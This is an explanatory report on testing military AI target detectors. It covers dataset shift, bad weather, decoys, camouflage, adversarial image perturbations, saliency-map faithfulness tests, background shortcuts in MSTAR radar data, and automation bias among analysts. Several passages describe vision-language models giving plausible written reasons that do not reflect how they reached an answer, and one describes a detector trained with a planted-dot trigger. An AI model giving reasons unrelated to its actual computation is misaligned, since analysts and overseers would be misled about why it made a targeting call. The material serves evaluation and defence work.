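In ship detection, too, a score depends heavily on the test set. On SSDD, a set of 1,160 radar images containing 2,456 ships, the published mAP@0.50 has risen from 78.8 per cent in 2017 to 99.6 per cent. But MSFA, one method in the survey's comparison, scored 97.9 per cent on SSDD and 83.7 per cent on HRSID, another set of ship images. This difference doesn't measure how well a model trained on one set performs on the other.

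Larger image collections should help. ATRNet-STAR has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, more than 13 times as many images as MSTAR. Models can also be pre-trained on large general collections, but these can lack some of what military users need. SkySense++, a large model for many kinds of satellite data, relies mainly on radar images with 10-metre resolution, in which most lorries are smaller than a pixel. Zhou and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet systematically verified how well radar detectors generalise to bad weather, partial cover and deformed targets.

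### Bad weather and the operating threshold

Shift also makes a detection threshold less reliable. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* used images from cameras on cars, so its percentages don't carry over to satellites, but its experiments separate effects that the accounts of Maven mix together. The researchers kept a standard detector unchanged and allowed it to miss 20 per cent of objects on average. With one threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1 per cent in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow brought the miss rate below 20 per cent in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

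Detection was much harder at night, when a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the limit on missed objects produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Even at the lowest threshold, 11 to 18 per cent of objects had no usable box, so a stricter limit of 10 per cent would have been impossible to meet. The conformal guarantee behind these thresholds holds only if the system correctly identifies the current condition, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from the camera image did not reliably detect fog.

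They also trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box was real. On other images from the same collection, its expected calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog scenes from a different collection, 17 per cent of the boxes that it scored at around 9.1 per cent were real. These scores were too low, whereas those in Simpson's test were far too high. A user who always lowers scores in unfamiliar conditions would therefore make some of them less accurate.

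Shift can also make a detector miss many objects while producing few false boxes. The paper cites a test in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street scenes and ran it on another. The detector missed 58.1 per cent of the objects, but only 13.2 per cent of its boxes were wrong. Someone who checked only the boxes might have concluded that it was working well.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

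Deception is a shift that an adversary causes on purpose. Its effects on precision and recall depend on the method of deception. The next table adds two invented cases to the earlier search near missile bases, where the detector found 90 of 100 launchers and made nine or ten false detections. In one, the adversary adds 100 decoys and the detector flags 80 of them. In the other, half of the launchers are camouflaged and the detector finds only 30 per cent of those.

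| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90% | 90% |
| 100 decoys | 50% | 90% |
| Half the launchers camouflaged | 86% | 60% |

Measuring only recall would miss the effect of the decoys, and checking only the marked boxes would miss most of the effect of the camouflage. Rescaling can lower the scores of decoys and launchers together, to about 0.5 in this example, but it cannot separate objects that look the same to the model.

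Testers should therefore report how often a detector flags decoys, and report recall separately for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets. Zhou and colleagues note that Leslie Novak, who worked on the first radar target-detection systems, reported detection probabilities for both kinds of target. Most papers now report accuracy or AP on standard sets, which hides the difference between the two. No decoy or camouflage figures for Maven seem to be public.

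Even a real vehicle can act as a decoy. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in which an AI program proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was the correct target for the exercise, but in a war a missile fired at a disused tank would be wasted, even though the detection would be correct by every measure of accuracy.

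An adversary may also interfere with the image itself. Zhou and colleagues warn that radar models can be sensitive to radio interference and to adversarial perturbations, which are small deliberate changes to an input that alter a model's output. Buyers can measure the effect by running the detector on altered and unaltered versions of the same images and comparing recall and false alarms. A good result does not show that the detector can handle alterations that were not tested.

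Adding a different kind of sensor can expose some deceptions, because an object that looks like a launcher in a photograph may not look like one on radar. This check is weaker if the detectors for both sensors were trained on images of the same few vehicles, since they may make the same mistakes.

### Noticing a shift in use

One defence is to test whether an image resembles the training data before trusting the detector's output. In the simplest version, the software measures a feature such as brightness and computes

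distance = |value − training mean| / training standard deviation

If training tiles have a mean brightness of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a snowy tile with a brightness of 0.75 is four standard deviations above the mean, and the system can send it to an analyst. Practical versions of this check combine hundreds of features from inside the network. Related methods, called open-set recognition, are designed to identify objects that belong to none of the known classes.

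This check works best for changes that affect the whole scene. It may miss a new type of launcher on a familiar airfield because the average barely changes, and it may miss a good decoy because decoys are designed to resemble the training examples. It also flags harmless differences. If it flags 1 per cent of ordinary tiles, an analyst will receive about 16 tiles from a 1,600-tile scene even when there is no real shift.

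Checking a random sample by hand gives direct evidence of errors. A hundred boxes are enough for a rough estimate of precision, but finding missed objects takes far more work. In the search of 200,000 objects, ten launchers remained among roughly 199,000 unmarked objects. A random sample of 1,000 unmarked objects would contain none of the ten about 95 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, analysts would have to examine about 51,000. Checking sites where other intelligence has already confirmed a launcher takes less work, but launchers at those sites may be easier to detect than the rest.

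Faster targeting leaves less time for these checks. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System's capacity rose from around 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day after it integrated large language models, and that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Checking even 2 per cent of 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours a day.

Monitoring the scores takes less work because it needs no new labels. A command can track the mean score, the number of detections per square kilometre and the share of each class, and investigate sudden changes. It can also estimate the number of false alarms by adding up 1 − *s* over all the boxes shown, where *s* is the score. For 100 boxes scored 0.90, the estimate is ten. In a case like Simpson's, where only 25 are correct, the real number would be 75, and monitoring the scores alone would not reveal the problem. Monitoring can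 also lead a command to suspect a fault when the detector works perfectly, since detections drop sharply when an army leaves its base.

Manson describes algorithmic drift as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use. Without retraining, a detector gives the same image the same scores every time, so any loss of accuracy comes from changes in the images, the objects or the processing before the detector. Monitoring should therefore record changes to sensors and software as well as the scores.

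### Retesting before a new theatre

Before using a detector in a new theatre, a command should test it on labelled images from that region, its seasons and the sensors it will use. Testing on a random tenth of an existing collection is a poor substitute, because those images may show the same bases as the training images, sometimes on the same day. Holding back whole regions and sensors from training is a better test of how the detector will perform on new ones. The command should report the result for each region separately, since a good average could hide very poor performance in one of them.

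Pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, according to Defense One. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, but Manson said that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On vessels with a single camera, even a splash of sea spray can interrupt tracking. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but Zhou and colleagues caution that differences between simulated and measured radar data often limit their use.

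Every retrained model needs the old tests as well as new ones, because learning new classes can make a network worse at recognising earlier ones. Test results also become outdated when conditions change. Testing Maven's models on intact Russian tanks in summer would not have shown how well they detected tanks in snow or without turrets, and the models had to detect both within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

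## Explaining a detection and testing the explanation

A retest can show that a detector does badly in a new theatre, but it can't show why, or whether a particular detection is wrong. Developers offer explanations to help with both problems. Suppose a detector marks a vehicle beside an earth bank as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.92. The analyst may ask which pixels produced the score, why the label is "launcher" and not "lorry", and what images, dates and earlier findings support the detection. Each question needs a different method, and most research has addressed the first.

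### Which pixels produced the score

A pixel map, also called a heat map or saliency map, gives every pixel a number for its influence on the output. The quickest methods use gradients. For a score *f* and a pixel *x_i*,

influence of pixel *i* = |∂*f* / ∂*x_i*|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the pixel's influence is 0.2. One backward pass through the network computes this influence, called the gradient, for every pixel, but the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. When a score is already near 1, the sigmoid is almost flat, so even the launcher's pixels can have gradients close to zero.

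Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses the network's feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where the network responded to a pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, then adds the maps together. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that this averaging mixes the contributions of separate objects. In one scene they cite, Grad-CAM highlighted only one of five aeroplanes.

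Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, found the opposite fault on the detector YOLOv3, where Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar class instead of the one in question. Their own method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the model. It extends a masking technique for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, had introduced, and it has four steps:

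1. Generate thousands of random masks, each hiding about half of the image in soft-edged patches.
2. Run the detector on every masked copy.
3. In each copy, find the box most similar to the original detection and compute a weight from that similarity.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up, so that pixels become bright if the detection tended to survive when they were visible.

The weight is

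weight = IoU × class similarity × objectness

where class similarity compares the two boxes' probabilities for all classes, and objectness is the detector's separate estimate that a box contains any object at all. (Detectors without such an estimate omit it.) Suppose a mask hides the launcher's cab but leaves the earth bank visible, and the detector still returns a box with an IoU of 0.90 and a class similarity of 0.95. The weight is about 0.86. Another mask hides the bank and leaves the cab, and the best remaining box has an IoU of 0.50 and a class similarity of 0.40, for a weight of 0.20. If thousands of masks repeat this pattern, the bank ends up brighter than the vehicle.

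With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on one graphics processor. At the YOLOv3 rate, a satellite scene of 1,600 tiles would take 31 hours, so an agency could produce such maps only for selected detections. The standard masks are also coarse. They start as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, so on a tile 640 pixels wide each cell is 40 pixels wide, the size of the whole aircraft in the earlier IoU example. A finer grid would need more masks and therefore more time.

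D-RISE can explain a box that the detector never returned, which is an unusual advantage. An analyst who finds a missed launcher can draw a box around it and request a saliency map. In one test, the map for a missed backpack still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network had found useful features but lost the object in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. A map with no bright area would suggest that the network had never learned to recognise the object.

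D-RISE also showed that detectors often use pixels outside the bounding box, such as ski poles when detecting skis or a tap when detecting a sink. This isn't always a fault, because human analysts use context too. But if the detector has already used the earth bank, an analyst shouldn't count it again as separate evidence.

### Why a launcher and not a lorry

A single heat map can't show why a detector chose one of two similar vehicle classes, because the same wheels and chassis may support both. D-RISE can produce a map for each label, and the difference between the maps shows which areas favoured one label over the other. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference between the maps showed that the surrounding objects led to the error.

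A system can also explain a detection by showing the analyst similar training examples. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues call such explanations instance-based in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). In a simple version, the network converts each vehicle crop into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the training crops with the closest lists. If four of the five nearest are launchers and the fifth is a crane lorry, the analyst knows to compare the detected vehicle with both types. The crops may still match because of the ground around the vehicles. To check, a developer can mask the vehicle and search again. If the same five crops come back, the match is probably due to the background.

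An explanation can also show which parts of an object the network relies on. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, aligned radar images of each vehicle type, moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across them and recorded how often the network still classified the vehicle correctly. Accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret area of several armoured vehicles, or the cabin and blade of a bulldozer. For the ZIL lorry, no part seemed to matter, possibly because two parts were each sufficient to identify it, so hiding either left the answer unchanged. If covering a part doesn't lower accuracy, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

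A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have produced a different label. For an image *x*, the method looks for an image *x*′ that minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖, subject to label(*x*′) = "lorry"

The analyst learns something useful if the smallest change that would reverse the detection is removing the raised missile tube, but should doubt the detection if that change is flattening the earth bank. Without further restrictions, the search tends to find faint noise that means nothing to a person, like the adversarial perturbations an opponent might use. The method's designer therefore has to limit the search to realistic changes and decide what counts as realistic.

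### The records behind a detection

Some of the most useful explanations come from a source record rather than from the network. The record can list the image's time, sensor and viewing angle, the model's version and operating threshold, and notes from analysts who have examined the site. A note that X displayed an inflatable launcher there in January may be more useful than any heat map. The analyst can use the model version to find the test results and score corrections that apply. Directive 203 calls for analysts to consider the same kinds of detail about other sources.

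Viewing angle is one case where a record can reveal a problem that a score hides. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, the radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, and tested them at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) absent from training. In one comparison, the training data lacked the test angle for every vehicle type. In the other, the data lacked it for only ten types at a time, as a real reference library might.

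| Gap to the training angle | Accuracy when all types lack the test angle | Accuracy on the missing types when only they lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

A more complete library made the missing types harder to recognise. At the 45° gap, the network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to types it had seen at the test angle, compared with the 75 per cent expected if its wrong guesses had been spread evenly across the other types. Shaya suggests that the appearance of the new angle had become a clue to the class. He describes the errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted only labels and reported no confidence scores.

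His remedy, which requires only the record, is for the software to compare the image's angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate class and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule could have flagged the change of viewing angle in Simpson's test of the Air Force model, regardless of the confidence the model reported.

### Written reasons

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can give a reason for a detection in ordinary words. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explores question answering on the MSTAR radar images and their accompanying data. An analyst using such a model might read "This is a T-72, because it has a low hull and a central turret."

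Such a sentence can be true of every T-72 yet be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. The model generates text that fits the image, the question and the words it has already produced. Nothing in that process requires the stated reason to match the computation that selected "T-72". A model could identify the vehicle from the grass around it and then give a standard description of the tank as its reason.

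A developer can test the sentence by covering the turret and asking the model again. If the model still mentions a turret, that part of the reason doesn't depend on the pixels it describes. If the model drops the turret from its reason but still answers "T-72", the turret wasn't necessary for the answer, though it may have been one of several sufficient clues. Without a test like this, an analyst should treat the sentence as a suggestion of what to look for in the image.

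### The deletion test

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what really influenced the output. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of their brightness on the heat map and records how quickly the score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. If *s*(*q*) is the score after deleting the brightest share *q*, and *t*(*q*) the score after inserting it,

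deletion area = ∫₀¹ *s*(*q*) d*q*

insertion area = ∫₀¹ *t*(*q*) d*q*

A faithful map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The next table gives invented results for the launcher beside the earth bank.

| Share of pixels deleted or inserted | Score, deleting by heat map | Score, deleting at random | Score, inserting by heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
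| 20% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

If straight lines join the points, the deletion area for the heat map is 0.2 × (0.92/2 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0/2), or about 0.22, compared with 0.52 for random deletion. The map therefore highlights pixels that matter to the detection. The insertion area is 0.73.

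Now suppose that the brightest fifth of the pixels covers the earth bank. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.40 with the vehicle still in view, so the map has passed the test, and it shows that the detector relied heavily on the bank. The analyst should therefore distrust the detection. A developer can confirm the fault by finding similar banks with nothing beside them and checking whether the detector marks launchers there.

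The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Black rectangles don't occur in ordinary satellite images, so the network's response to one is weak evidence about the field. In an infrared band, the zero values used to black out pixels may be physically impossible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that results also depend on the size of the deleted patches and on whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one. *Soft-CAM* (2025), also a medical paper, deletes patches of 33 by 33 pixels, which in many satellite images would remove both a car and its surroundings.

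Petsiuk and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on all of YOLOv3's detections in a COCO test set, using the D-RISE similarity in place of the score. They also used the pointing game, which measures the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the labelled object.

| Method | Pointing game (object outline) | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
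| Grad-CAM | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE did best on all three, but its lead over plain gradients on deletion is tiny. The pointing game also assumes that the detector relies on the object itself. It would count a faithful map of the launcher detection as a miss, because the map's brightest pixel is on the bank, and would count a misleading map centred on the vehicle as a hit.

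### Random weights, small changes and planted clues

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't require anyone to know the right explanation. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. Bauer and colleagues quote the 2018 paper's finding that some widely used methods were independent of both the training data and the model's parameters. Such a method may work like an edge detector, tracing the outline of a launcher whether or not the network can recognise one. D-RISE passed the check because its maps became unintelligible once the weights were random.

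Passing a randomisation test rules out one kind of useless map, but the map may still be uninformative. Another randomisation measure compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a different class, since the two should differ. When Klotz and colleagues applied this measure to satellite images, maps of random numbers scored higher than the maps from all five real explanation methods.

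Stability is another requirement. If a small change to the image leaves the prediction the same, the map should also stay roughly the same. One measure takes the worst case among many small changes δ:

instability = max ‖map(*x*) − map(*x* + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites experiments in which changes too faint to see altered the explanation maps, so an adversary might be able to corrupt an explanation as well as a detection. Changes used to test a map's stability should resemble real noise, which Klotz and colleagues describe as multiplicative speckle in radar images and usually additive noise in optical ones. A map can be stable and still be wrong, as when it always highlights the centre of the box.

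The strongest test of an explanation is to plant a clue in the training images whose effect the developer already knows. Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's box and at the opposite corner of every stop sign's. On images without dots, its average precision was about 11 per cent lower for hydrants and 13 per cent lower for stop signs than a normal detector's. A dot on an empty background could produce a false hydrant, and D-RISE highlighted the dot as the cause. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and a bright dot is much easier to see on a heat map than a texture spread across the whole background.

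### How well the tests work on overhead images

Researchers have rarely run such tests on overhead imagery. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing papers on explanation. Only 16 of those papers evaluated their explanations quantitatively, and the others relied mostly on people looking at the maps.

One study applied five explanation methods and ten measures of explanation quality to three satellite datasets. It also tested how reliable the measures were. A good measure's score should barely change when the image or the model is slightly disturbed, but should respond when the disturbance is large enough to change the predicted class. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the two stability measures scored 0.79 and 0.68, and the two randomisation measures scored 0.68 and 0.60. The faithfulness measures scored 0.60 and 0.56, and the measures of whether the explanation map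 falls on the labelled area scored 0.52 and 0.51.

The datasets contain land cover such as forest and farmland, which often fills most of an image. Deleting a few pixels of forest changes little because plenty of forest remains, and any explanation map falls inside a label that covers the whole image. Both problems should be milder for vehicle detection because a launcher occupies a small area. The reliability of one faithfulness measure rose from 0.61 to 0.75 when the researchers replaced deleted pixels with average values instead of black and removed the least important areas first.

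Bauer and colleagues found that a network's apparent quality depends on the choice of explanation method. They applied nine methods to six networks, using 400 radar images of military vehicles. One method produced maps that looked faithful for only two of the networks, while another did so for all six. A supplier could pick the combination of method and measure that makes its network look best, so a buyer should choose both before seeing any results.

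### Background clutter in MSTAR

The MSTAR radar collection is the best-studied case of a hidden shortcut in military imagery. Each image shows a vehicle as bright points, its shadow as a dark area behind it, and clutter, the echoes from the surrounding ground. According to Shaya, researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that the training and test images shared the same clutter and that recognition methods were exploiting it.

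Belloni and colleagues trained a network on complete images and then blacked out regions in the test images.

| Visible regions | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network correctly identified one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, 70 per cent of the time when shown only the clutter and 6 per cent of the time when shown only the vehicle. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the black masks, because the network had never trained on images with black areas.

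Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured each region's share with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among players who produced it together. With *v*(*S*) as the result when only the set of regions *S* is visible and *n* as the number of regions, region *i* receives

φ_i = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

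where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't include *i*. Belloni's percentages can serve as an illustration. Assuming 10 per cent accuracy when nothing is visible, clutter receives

⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points

Of the 88 points between 10 and 98 per cent, the vehicle receives 41.5 and the shadow 13.5. The remaining 33 points, about 38 per cent of the difference, go to clutter.

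Li and colleagues applied the formula to class scores from eight networks and found that clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. ConvNeXtTiny had both the highest share and the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, so anyone choosing a model by its benchmark score would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

They traced part of the effect to the contrast between vehicle and clutter, which varied by vehicle type in much the same way in the training and test images. Randomising this contrast reduced clutter's share, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

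Studies using heat maps have reached opposite conclusions about whether networks rely on background clutter to classify vehicles. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM in 2018 on a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used heat maps, including Grad-CAM's, to argue that clutter played no role in its network. The two networks may have differed, but a bright spot on the vehicle doesn't rule out a diffuse contribution from the ground. Settling the question requires changing the background and measuring the effect on the network's output.

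Shaya did this with a modern network that he trained and tested on the same kind of masked image, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar black areas. He also repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a dataset designed to be harder than MSTAR. Its published total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so it has about 97,000 distinct images.

| Test | Full image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Chance |
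|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a frame of ground 16 pixels wide was enough to identify the vehicle almost three-quarters of the time. This shows how much information the background contains, but not how much of it a network uses when the vehicle is also visible. In the new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by eight points, which is more direct evidence that the network had been using the background and was misled by it.

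The official ATRNet-STAR test on familiar scenes also makes the shortcut easy to use, because it splits the images at random between the training and test sets. Shaya notes that views of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. The test set can therefore contain near-copies of training images, including the ground.

The background explains only part of the failure on new scenes. Accuracy on full images fell 74 points from 96.8 per cent in the training scenes, and removing the surroundings recovered eight of those points. However, the "surroundings removed" images still contained some ground. Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels, and roughly two thirds of that square lies outside the median vehicle's 45 by 45 box. A tighter mask might recover more of the loss, or it might remove the vehicle's shadow and lower accuracy.

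Training on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the first network on full MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent, higher than the first network. In the new ATRNet-STAR scenes, it scored 16.8 per cent on full images and 26.1 per cent with the surroundings removed. Shaya tested only one such model with one training recipe, so other models or recipes may give different results.

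*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes a network that separates vehicles from clutter without hand-drawn outlines, and reports leading results on both collections. Using the clutter also raises scores on familiar scenes, so a high score there can't show that the separation worked. Results on new backgrounds would be better evidence.

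Unlike an MSTAR network, a detector that searches a whole scene must also tell vehicles from bare ground, so it may rely on different shortcuts, such as tracks, hangars or earth banks. The same experiment can test for these, with launchers pasted onto new backgrounds and the usual backgrounds left empty.

### Should opaque models be explained or replaced?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that after-the-fact explanations don't accurately describe how a neural network decides. According to Bauer and colleagues, she regards them as summary statistics of how predictions relate to features. She also objects that the explanation maps for a correct and an incorrect classification can look much the same.

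Her alternative is a model whose reasoning people can follow directly. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) takes this approach for radar, on the grounds that opaque decisions limit the practical use of current networks. For a launcher, such a model might report separate findings for the chassis, the tube and the cab, and combine them by a rule the analyst can read. The analyst could then reject the finding about the tube and see whether the label changes.

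Bauer and colleagues accept that explanations don't always reproduce what a model does, but recommend using them cautiously, with measures of how far to trust each one. Petsiuk and colleagues' work supports using explanations in development. They averaged explanation maps over many detections and found that the detector used taps to find sinks, which they had not expected. A developer who sees such a pattern can test it on new images, so an occasional wrong map wastes some time but does little harm. A targeting cell with one image and one detection usually can't run that test, so it may not notice a wrong map.

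The radar evidence favours this division of labour. Masking experiments on thousands of images established that MSTAR's background was informative, whereas heat maps of individual images led researchers to opposite conclusions. A map of a single detection can tell an analyst where to look, but it shouldn't raise the probability that the label is correct. (Whether it improves analysts' decisions is a separate question, which only experiments with people can answer.)

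Models that explain a detection by listing the parts they found, such as a launcher's tube, need the same tests as other models. A network still has to find the tube in the pixels, and if every launcher in its training images stood beside an earth bank, it may report a tube wherever there is a bank. The rule that turns the listed parts into a detection would be easy to follow, but its input would be wrong. Developers should therefore delete the tube and move the bank in test images, and check each listed part separately, before an analyst relies on the list.

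## How analysts use scores and explanations

Agencies rely on analysts to catch a detector's errors. How many errors an analyst catches depends on their skill and on whether they judge each detection independently of the machine.

Suppose a detector returns 1,000 detections, of which 200 are false. A reviewer who examines each one and catches 90 per cent of the false ones leaves 20. An equally skilled reviewer who accepts half of the detections on the machine's word passes 100 false ones unexamined and misses 10 of the other 100, which leaves 110. With *E* false detections, a share *d* accepted without examination and a share *c* of the examined errors caught,

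false detections left = *E* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)]

A more skilled reviewer still misses the false detections on which they defer to the AI. If a reviewer defers on half of 200 false detections (*d* = 0.5), raising the share they catch among the rest (*c*) from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the number left only from 110 to 101. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 90 per cent but defers on the same detections leaves 101 as well. If neither reviewer deferred and their misses were independent, two would be left.

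Rare targets make review much less effective. The earlier search of 200,000 objects produced about 1,000 false detections and 90 correct ones. Even the careful reviewer leaves about 100 false detections, so more than half of the final list is wrong. With the deferential reviewer, about 86 per cent of the final list is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that objects the detector mistakes for targets don't fool the reviewer. If 50 of the original 200 false detections are good decoys and the careful reviewer catches only ten of them, 55 false detections remain instead of 20.

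### Advice on identifying aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment that tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

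Among people advised by the AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners who knew enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits.

These percentages combine right and wrong advice, though, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take a well-tested system's advice. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

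*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample, of similar age and education, on the same task. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the public. The AI was wrong in only about half of these trials, so the rates when its advice was wrong are roughly twice as high. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the researchers estimated those rates at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

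Cadets also switched more often when the source of advice was well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could therefore be effective. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it did not assign training at random. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice.

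### What scores and explanations change

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether showing a confidence score helps people decide when to follow a model. Seventy-two online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Without scores, they chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was very high or close to chance. With scores, they chose it more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent.

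The participants' accuracy didn't improve. They were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, the model was right 75 per cent of the time, and both struggled with the same cases. A low score was therefore a signal to rely on their own judgement just when it was poor. Scores should help more if the analyst has information that the detector lacks, such as an intercepted message or last week's image.

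The scores in this experiment were also well calibrated. With overconfident scores like those in Simpson's Air Force test, the same display would have encouraged people to accept errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, which were bars showing how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The bars had no detectable effect, but only nine people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

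*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,626 online workers. With help from an AI about as accurate as they were, the workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

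That average combines gains and losses. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people who saw the explanation did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust the AI because these errors were easy to spot.

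The logic explanations are comparable to the written reasons that vision-language models give. A researcher wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. None of the arguments described how the model had chosen its answer, but people still found them persuasive. Analysts working with images may have some protection that people doing these text tasks didn't, because they can check whether a missile tube the model describes is in the image.

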